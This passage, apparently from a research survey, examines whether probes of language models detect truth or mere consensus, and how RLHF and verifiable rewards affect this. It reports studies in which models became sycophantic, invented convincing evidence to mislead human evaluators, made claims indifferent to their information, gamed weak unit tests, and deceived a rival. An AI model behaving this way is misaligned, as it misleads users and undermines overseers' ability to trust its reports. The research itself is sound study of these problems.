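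The result is about groups of sources, and the model cannot tell from the arithmetic which group is right. "True" and "false" are the researchers' names for two meanings of an operator. Swapping the names in the version with A, B, C and D would not have changed the equations or what the model learned from them. Real text contains more clues, since measurements and later events sometimes show which sources are unreliable. But a group of sources can be generally reliable and still share a mistake. Before 1980, for example, medical journals and textbooks would have been central to any truthful persona, and they were wrong about what causes ulcers.

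In the same small world, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to recover the true answer to an equation and another to recover the false answer, both from activations just before the model answered. The first succeeded 92–100% of the time and the second 79–96%, depending on the agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded at most 48% of the time. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one according to the agent. If large models do this too, a probe may find an answer that the model computed only because some other speaker would give it.

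Even a model that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones doesn't always use that ability. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models write summaries from two sources and instructed them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the other source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a language model that graded them.

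### What a shared bit saves

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a standard coding method can store a text in about as many bits as the predictor's total loss on it. This gives another argument for a truth feature, because the truth is a short summary of many documents.

Suppose 100 documents each answer the same yes-or-no question, and each matches some shared bit with probability 0.9. Without the bit, "yes" and "no" are equally likely in every document, so coding the documents separately costs 100 bits. If the code stores the shared bit first, a document that matches it costs 0.15 bits and one that doesn't costs 3.32. The average total is

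1 + 100 × H₂(0.9) ≈ 1 + 46.9 = 47.9 bits

Storing one bit saves about 52 bits. If the documents' authors make mistakes independently and each is right 90% of the time, the stored bit almost certainly matches the truth, because a majority of 100 such authors is practically never wrong.

But the bit records whichever answer the sources tend to give. Suppose the writers all learned the answer from one textbook, which is correct on 80% of questions, and each document matches the textbook with probability 0.9. A document then matches the truth with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The table compares four ways to code the documents.

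| What the code stores before the documents | Average total in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| The truth | 83.7 |
| The textbook's answer | 47.9 |
| The truth, then the textbook's answer | 48.6 |

Storing the truth alone is better than storing nothing, but much worse than storing the textbook's answer. Once the code includes the textbook's answer, adding the truth only makes the code longer. A model under pressure to compress these documents would represent the consensus, and would gain nothing by also representing the truth where the two differ. This is also why a better predictor can be more likely to repeat a popular misconception.

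### Training on contradictory answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how the structure of errors matters by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one version the false solutions contained random errors, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

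Krestnikov shows that when errors are random, comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single false one is a misleading test of whether a model favors the truth. If an error could take ten forms, a model that merely matched frequencies might give the correct solution 50% and each false one 5%. The correct solution would be more probable in every comparison, even though the model didn't favor the truth. He therefore compared the correct solution with all the false ones the error generator could produce, taken together, so that frequency matching scores exactly 50%.

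By this measure, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share when the errors were random and a 48.8% share when the errors followed the consistent rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models trained on the same problems did not favor the correct solutions even when the errors were random. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct share was 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent rule.

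A popular myth is more like the consistent rule than like random slips, because everyone who believes it makes the same mistake. When Krestnikov made the consistent false solutions four times as common as the correct ones, his smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. He then tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models also showed no preference for the original paragraphs when both versions were equally common.

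These results fit the calculation with the textbook, but they don't establish that compression is the cause. Krestnikov originally argued that the longer a false rule's description is, the more strongly a model should resist the rule. He tested this with rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million weights, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. He withdrew the claim because the share did not rise with the number of constants. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main pattern, because the model slightly preferred the truth even though a rule with one constant is perfectly consistent.

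Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared. The larger models could learn this rule, and the correct share fell to 43–45%. The models still gave the correct solution more probability than the false one the digit selected, and Krestnikov notes that they may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic. His models are small and most of his data is synthetic, so the results suggest what prediction can do but don't measure what it does in a current assistant.

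### Facts that fit one map

The calculation with 100 documents treats each question as unrelated to the others. Many facts constrain one another, however, which is a stronger reason to expect learning to predict text to produce something beyond consensus. For example, the latitudes and longitudes of 50 cities are only 100 numbers, but they determine all 1,225 distances between the cities. A model that predicts many distances can therefore save space by storing a map instead of each distance.

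Suppose every guidebook copies the same wrong distance between two of the cities. The map still gives the right distance, because the other 1,224 distances determine where the cities are. To predict the guidebooks, the model needs the map and one stored exception. It might then represent two distances for that pair, one that fits the map and one that matches the guidebooks. A probe could in principle find the map's distance even while the model outputs the guidebooks' distance, though researchers would still need a way to tell which one the model represents as true.

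This only works for errors that conflict with other facts. If every source places a city 100 kilometres too far east and calculates its distances from there, those distances will all fit a false map. An isolated fact, such as a minor poet's birthday, is connected to few other facts that could expose an error. As with the biopsy reports in the ulcer example, a careful person who compared all the distances would reach the same answer as the map.

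Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their toy data had no links between facts. Krestnikov tried something closer to the map by adding steps that checked results from one kind of problem against another, while keeping the consistent false rules. His smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. For models with 86 million weights, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but he measured the preference only by comparing pairs, which can exaggerate it.

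Larger models can combine distances as the argument requires, but not reliably. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) further trained checkpoints of OLMo3, a family of open models, on statements such as "Distance from city123 to Beijing is 1800 km" and then asked which city "city123" was. The ability to name the city appeared and disappeared from one checkpoint to another.

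They found the same instability when they tested what is true against what sounds true. They showed the models obvious claims with correct labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. One surprising truth was that a day on Mercury, from one sunrise to the next, lasts longer than its year. Both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" fit the examples, and the models switched between the two as pretraining went on. Experts accept the surprising truths too, so the test can't rule out that a model labeling them correctly is following expert consensus.

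The switches could be abrupt. In a similar test, the examples' answers ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-weight model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% over about 40 billion tokens of training, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. They observed only the models' answers, so a truth feature may have persisted in the activations while the models stopped using it. But if the features themselves change this quickly, a probe's result on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

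## How human feedback and verifiable rewards change what is tracked

A pretrained model that represents stress as the main cause of ulcers may be doing well at its only task so far, predicting text. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that such a model's states are generally not beliefs, even if they represent the world. They think post-training can turn some of these states into beliefs by giving them a new goal, truthfulness. Whether this happens depends on what post-training rewards.

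### From a training signal to a standard

Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a belief is defective simply because it is false. For example, someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake even if it made them more confident in the kitchen.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for a pretrained model's states is predictive accuracy rather than truth, because training adjusts them to predict the next token. A state is defective if it contributes to the wrong probabilities, so a simplified and false picture of the world isn't defective if it predicts the text best. Training on mostly true text doesn't change this if the text is true only by accident. But they allow that truth could become the standard if developers select the text for being true, connect the model to a camera,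 or reward truthful answers.

Selected text shows a weakness in this argument. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same million pages in the same order, but one chose the pages because they were true and the other because they were cheap. Both models end up with the same weights, so if only one of them has beliefs, no probe could reveal which. A standard of correctness determines what counts as a mistake, but not how often a feature is mistaken.

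Rewarding truthful answers changes the model's weights, but the reward depends only on what the model says. A model can earn more reward by representing the facts better, or by keeping its representations as they are and changing how it turns them into answers. In the second case, it is unclear why the representations should acquire a new standard of correctness.

Hofweber and colleagues also concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument has the same problem. Hofweber and colleagues compare this to the worry that perception shows us only how things appear. But someone who misjudges the height of a step will stumble, while a model that learns a rater's false belief may get no such correction.

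### Rewarding what raters accept

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects its reward only if it affects how raters judge the answer.

Training on human feedback can make a model more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. We would expect this if raters are more accurate than the average web page, but their feedback doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

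Raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users so much that it had become unreliable.

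*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers make up a larger share of the high-reward answers than of the model's answers overall. In the standard mathematical account, RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and endorsing it earns a reward of 1 while correcting it earns 0. With β = 1, the new rate is

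0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%

With β = 0.5, it is 76%. The calculation involves only the answers, so the model could represent the mistake as a mistake throughout.

A sycophantic model agrees with the person asking, whose views may be neither popular nor expert. To agree with both a flat-earther and an astronomer, it has to track what each of them believes, so rewarding agreement favours models that represent the speaker's beliefs. When users reveal no opinion, the reward favours answers a typical rater would accept, which are closer to a consensus.

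The feature that produces agreement need not represent approval. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, distinguishes agreeing out of warmth, for social reasons, and to avoid conflict. It found that these can look alike in text but have separable internal representations. The ordinary post-trained model's activations were closest to those for conflict avoidance, although researchers usually describe sycophancy as seeking approval.

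Human approval of a model's answers can rise without the answers becoming more correct, even when raters are trying to judge correctly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

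For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. The last two columns below cover only questions the language model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
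| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong answers became much less persuasive than under the original rewards. So flaws in the reward explain most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

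These results don't show whether the model represented its persuasive wrong answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own model. The probe's training examples were just the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" or "no", so it may never have detected truth. The model may have represented the wrong answers as right, or it may have represented them as wrong in a way the probe missed.

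### When the model has the facts

One way to reduce this uncertainty is to give the model the facts in its prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a shopping assistant. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth. In each scenario, a user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or doesn't settle the question. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

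The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| The assistant's information | Claims before RLHF | Claims after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the assistant's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the first token of its answer as a measure of belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

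BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the measured belief and the claim, with the claim counted as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Suppose a model's measured belief that a product has a certain feature is 0.9 for each of 50 products and 0.1 for each of 50 others. If it claims the feature only for the first 50, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 40 of the others, r falls to 1/3 and the index rises to 0.67, although no belief has changed. Because the index measures indifference rather than lying, a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0.

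After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. The shopping results support this, but the measure of belief comes from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and RLHF may change those answers too. Hofweber and colleagues propose a similar measure, the probability of answers like "yes" divided by the total probability of answers like "yes" and "no". They warn that it doesn't work for models that can lie. A probe would not depend on the model's answers in this way. Even with a probe, the experiment could only separate what the model represents from what it says. It couldn't test whether the model represents what is true or what people would say, because the public has no opinion about an invented product.

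### No credit for "I don't know"

Some grading encourages a model to state uncertain answers as fact, even when the grader has the right answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for models' guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a model that is 20% confident averages 0.2 points by guessing and gets none by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who train a model with this kind of grading, or choose training methods by these scores, will favour models that guess.

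Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

A guess scores above zero on average only if the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.5, a guess at 20% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

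That works as a rule for scoring a model that can already estimate its confidence. Used as a training reward, it can make the model drift towards answering nothing, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). Suppose the model answers with probability q = σ(v), where training adjusts v, and an answer earns s points on average. The expected reward is qs, and its derivative with respect to v is q(1 − q)s. If early mistakes push q down to 1%, this derivative is about 0.01s, compared with 0.25s when q is 50%. Training then gives the model very little push to start answering again, even if it would now answer correctly.

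A model may word a guess the same way as a known fact, while its activations still differ. After post-training, its output probabilities are a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

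### Checks that don't ask for an opinion

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a unit test (a short program that checks another program's output) or a comparison with a known answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. If every rater believes that 17 × 23 is 381, human feedback will reward that answer, but a check using a calculator will reward 391. A unit test similarly depends on what a program does, not on how it looks to a reader. Such checks can therefore penalize a model for repeating people's mistakes, which labels from the same people cannot do.

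Some automatic checks still depend on opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checking, unit tests and database lookups as examples of automatic checks. A proof checker applies rules of logic, but a database contains what people have recorded. A model checked against a medical database from 1975 would have been rewarded for blaming ulcers on stress.

A verifiable reward can fail by rejecting a right answer, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that it can fail only by accepting a wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a mathematics problem and lose the reward because it writes the answer in a different format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In February 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, found tests that reject correct solutions.

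In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. One resulting program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the reward required passing every test, an average of 34 per problem, more programs were correct and the evaluators' confidence was better calibrated. An automatic check can therefore miss the same errors as the people it replaces, and a more thorough check catches some of them.

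Most claims cannot be checked automatically, and it is unclear whether training on verifiable rewards changes how a model represents them. If a model uses the same feature to judge calculations and claims about ulcers, improving that feature for calculations may also improve its judgments about ulcers. But the model could earn the same reward by learning to find answers that pass the checks, without changing how it represents other claims.

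Better scores on questions that training did not check would not show whether a model represents what is true or what people would say. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some reported gains come from models answering confidently where they used to abstain, from more generous test conditions, or from test questions that appeared in the training data. A better test would use claims that the consensus gets wrong and compare a probe's scores on them before and after the model is trained.

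Reinforcement learning on one task can change a model's output on another without obviously changing what its activations contain. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an open model with 7 billion weights through 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while probes refitted to its activations showed no trend in how well they could find that information. The activations may still have lost some of the information without the probes detecting it. The experiment also didn't test whether the model represents what is true.

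### Truth directions before and after post-training

Bao and colleagues found the separation in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it existed before post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared this model's truth direction with those of two post-trained versions. One had received only supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and the other was Meta's finished assistant. Du and colleagues calculated each direction from five sets of statements, using Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages, and tested it on a sixth.

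The table shows how accurately two probes classified the assistant's activations.

| Test statements | Probe fitted to the assistant | Probe fitted to the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The pretrained model's probe did about as well as the assistant's own, and adding its direction to the assistant's activations switched answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively. The same kind of comparison did show a change in how models refuse harmful requests. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate from 98% to 1%, but removing the pretrained model's refusal direction left the rate at 95%.

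So post-training seems to preserve whatever the truth probe detects in these statements. But Du and colleagues took the activations from the end of a prompt that asked the model to label the statement, so the direction may partly encode the word the model was about to output. Their statements were also simple and unambiguous, so a direction that tracked consensus would have produced much the same results.

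Larger changes appear when a model agrees with a user's mistake. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) fitted probes to other kinds of true and false statements and used them to detect sycophantic lies. It scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a truthful answer above a lie, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
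| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that post-trained models still represent when they are being sycophantic, but that this representation differs more from those of other kinds of untruth. This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, because the direction for plain facts could stay the same while the activations for sycophantic answers move away from it.

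Post-training can also change how the truth direction relates to information about the speaker. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) had successive versions of one open model check claims posted by people with different jobs. The direction for the poster's status stayed broadly the same, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.7 in the deep layers (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). In the pretrained model it pointed partly away from the direction for "false", with a similarity of −0.24, but this opposition disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. The effect of status on the model's verdicts was small and reached its full size during supervised fine-tuning, but the corresponding internal effect kept growing during later training on preferences, from 0.005 to 0.011.

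However, differences between probe results are easy to overinterpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that had learned to tell an ally the truth and deceive a rival. At first, the models trained by reward looked very different internally from those trained another way. When the study compared models that behaved equally well, the large difference did not reappear on five of six measures, though two of those five could not have detected it. The result on the sixth went against the idea that reward training hides the truth. A probe's score depends on the model, the prompts and how researchers fitted the probe, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.62 may partly reflect how the post-trained model responds to the prompts.

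## Building test statements on which truth and human opinion differ

Du and colleagues' comparison used simple facts, which couldn't show whether a probe detects truth or consensus. Bao and colleagues concede that truth probes in general probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. To distinguish truth from consensus, a test needs many statements on which they differ.

### Two labels for every statement

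Researchers first choose the group whose opinion they want to rule out, such as adults in Brazil or doctors who treat ulcers. They then give every statement two labels. The truth label comes from evidence that doesn't depend on the group's opinion, such as measurements or a calculation. The consensus label comes from a survey of the group. The two labels sort the statements into four cells, shown here for a public that shares some common misconceptions.

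| | The group accepts it | The group rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France | A day on Mercury, from sunrise to sunrise, lasts longer than its year |
| False | People use only a tenth of their brains | Paris is the capital of Spain |

The disagreement set consists of false claims that the group accepts and true claims that it rejects. A test needs both, because if it had only popular myths, a probe that gave every familiar saying a low score would appear to detect truth.

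The survey has to be large enough to show which way the group leans. If 55 of 100 respondents accept a claim, the margin of error is about ten points, so most of the group may reject it. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping only claims that, for example, at least 70% or at most 30% of respondents accept. They should also record the exact share who accept each claim, because if a probe's scores for false claims rise steadily with that share, the probe is probably picking up opinion.

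Sturgeon and colleagues built all four cells for the beliefs of 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five typical of an era. Each character had 120 statements per cell, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and Claude Opus 4.7 checked. Darwin and the other characters can't be surveyed, so the consensus labels depend on a language model's estimate of what they would have accepted.

### What the overall score hides

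Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 statements are in the disagreement set. One probe tracks consensus perfectly, and another tracks truth with a 5% error rate in every cell. Both classify 950 statements correctly. The table compares this test with one that has 250 statements in each cell.

| Test | Statements counted | Consensus reader | Truth reader with 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disagreements | All 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
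| 50 disagreements | Only the 50 | 0% | About 95% |
| 250 in each cell | All 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 250 in each cell | Only the 500 disagreements | 0% | 95% |

Researchers can tell these two probes apart with only 50 statements on which truth and human opinion differ, if they score those statements separately. The balanced test gives a more precise result. The margin of error around an accuracy of 95% is about six points with 50 statements and about two with 500.

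Real probes may respond to both truth and consensus, and accuracy can hide this. Suppose a probe's average scores are 0.9 for true claims that people accept, 0.6 for false claims they accept, 0.4 for true claims they reject and 0.1 for false claims they reject. Truth raises the score by 0.3, whether or not people accept the claim, and acceptance raises it by 0.5. If every score is close to its group's average and the cutoff is 0.5, the probe misclassifies every claim on which truth and opinion differ. Its accuracy on those claims would suggest that it tracks only consensus, but the average scores for the four groups show that it also responds to truth.

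### Where the disagreements come from

The table compares five sources of test statements.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | Whether a probe follows popular belief against the facts | Whether it only recognises famous myths |
| Differences between lay and expert opinion | Which group's opinion a probe follows | Whether it follows the experts or the facts |
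| Superseded science | Whether a probe follows what experts used to think | Whether it follows today's consensus, if the model has read modern text |
| Computed facts nobody has written down | Whether a probe works where no one has stated an opinion | Whether it follows what a person would conclude after doing the calculation |
| Events after the training cutoff | Whether wording or leaked data gives the answer away | Whether a probe reads truth, since the model can't know the outcome |

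Popular misconceptions are easy to find, but a model's training data often includes the correction along with the myth. The model may represent "People use only a tenth of their brains" as a famous mistake without having any general ability to tell truth from opinion. Researchers can reduce this problem by using less famous differences between lay and expert opinion, but they then have to survey both groups.

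Superseded science is a weak test because it doesn't separate truth from modern expert opinion. Victorian physicists accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, but today's physicists reject the claim, so a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks modern expert opinion would both give it a low score. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating false claims a character would have believed from false claims the character would have rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is evidence that their truth probe doesn't just track what people of the time believed, but it could still be tracking today's consensus. The ulcer claim would be a better test for a model trained only on text from before 1980, because the experts in its training data were wrong.

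Calculations can produce true claims that people reject because of a mistake nobody has specifically corrected. For example, a debt that grows by 7% a year is more than 500 times as large after a century (about 868 times), but someone who forgets about compounding will expect it to be only eight times as large. A program can supply the truth label, and a survey can show whether people reject the claim. However, if the probe gives the claim a low score, the model may just not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. Researchers can check this by letting the model write out its working on similar problems and comparing the results.

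Events after the training cutoff are mainly useful for checking the test. If a probe does much better than chance on them, the training data may include later text, or the true statements may differ from the false ones in style. A capable model could also have forecast some of the events correctly, so surprising outcomes are better for this check.

Researchers can also create disagreements by training false facts into a model, which lets them study lies and sincere errors under controlled conditions.

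### TruthfulQA then and now

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the best-known collection of misconceptions, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. To find questions that would also mislead a model, they tried drafts on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote the other 380 without testing them on GPT-3.

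In Lin and colleagues' main tests, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues also turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each, and larger models did better on these. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. So the larger models probably did worse because of the misconceptions themselves, which would be expected if better text predictors are better at repeating common mistakes.

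That pattern no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models often got the highest scores. Even models without post-training seemed to improve with size. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) gives a range of 55–83% for modern post-trained models. These figures depend heavily on the grader. One set of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59%, 70% or 83% for being both truthful and informative, depending on the language model that judged them and its instructions. Sun's own experiments used models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, so they don't show how the largest current systems perform.

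TruthfulQA, which was not designed as a four-cell test, has truth labels but no survey of how many people believe each false answer. The labels come from public sources such as Wikipedia, so they can't separate truth from informed opinion. Outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the labels, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. If 6% of the labels were wrong, a method that always identified the truth would score only 94%.

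Many of the answers can also be identified as true or false from their wording. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested this version with a classifier that used only six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, and it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is natural in a benchmark about myths, because true answers often deny them, but a probe fitted to these answers may learn to detect denial and then fail on surprising truths.

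Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, the classifier ranked true answers above false ones 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The smaller set is better for fitting probes, but it still lacks consensus labels.

### CommonClaim and what a typical adult would say

The CommonClaim dataset has labels for human opinion but not for truth. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) built it for *Explore, Establish, Exploit* by collecting 20,000 sentences written by a version of GPT-3 and having two contractors label each one. The contractors judged whether a typical adult would find the sentence accurate or inaccurate, and could choose "neither" for opinions, vague claims and facts that few people know.

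By these labels, 60% of the sentences were true by common knowledge, 22% were false and 18% were neither. "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" was labelled true. The claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived was labelled "neither" because, according to Casper and colleagues, the answer is not commonly known.

The labels are only a rough measure of consensus. Each sentence has only two, both predictions of what other adults think. The two contractors who labeled each sentence chose the same label for 60.5% of the sentences and opposite labels for 11.7%. All the contractors spoke English, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge cultural biases in the results. Using a language model instead would not have solved the problem, at least in 2023, when ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones on only 54% of the sentences.

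Some researchers studying truth probes have nevertheless treated these labels as a record of what is true. According to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Marks and Tegmark took the sentences labelled true or false and balanced the two groups, which left 4,450. If a false sentence in that set is labelled "true" because most people believe it, a probe that correctly classifies it as false is marked wrong. Fact-checking the sentences and adding a second label for the result would make such cases useful for separating truth from opinion. The camel claim, for example, would be labelled as a false statement that people accept.

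### Statements the model has no view on

Consensus labels need a third value for claims on which people have no opinion, as do tests of a model's beliefs. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three sets of statements, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each set includes true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers label this last kind "neither" because no model could have learned whether, for example, Staakess is in Marbate.

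Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Probes fitted only to true and false statements often classified statements about invented names with confidence, even when the procedure allowed them to abstain. A probe trained on all three categories, using every token in the sentence, did better and carried over better from one set of statements to another. It is therefore risky to treat a confident score from an ordinary probe as evidence that the model represents the statement as true or false. But invented names are unfamiliar strings of letters, so the third category may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these statements need further checks as stand-ins for things a model hasn't learned.

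In one probe, the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a claim can score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood. If a probe gives a popular myth a low truth score, researchers should also score the myth's negation. Low scores for both would suggest that the model doesn't represent the myth as either true or false, or that the probe can't detect whether it does.

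The labels can also differ from what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never come across Bissau has no reason to represent it that way. Researchers can screen out such statements by testing whether the model knows the relevant evidence. For the claim about brains, they could ask what scans show and what happens after damage to different areas, and keep the claim if the model answers correctly. In a test of truth against consensus, this is better than keeping only the statements that the model itself answers correctly, because that would remove the cases where the model follows the consensus and make almost any probe appear to track truth.

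### Other differences between the cells

**Negation.** Adding "not" to a popular myth turns a false accepted claim into a true rejected one. If researchers produced all their true rejected claims this way, a probe could identify that cell by the word "not". Researchers can avoid this by writing 125 affirmative claims for each cell and then negating all 500, which gives 250 statements per cell, half of them negated. For example, negating the true claim "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year" produces a false claim that many people would accept.

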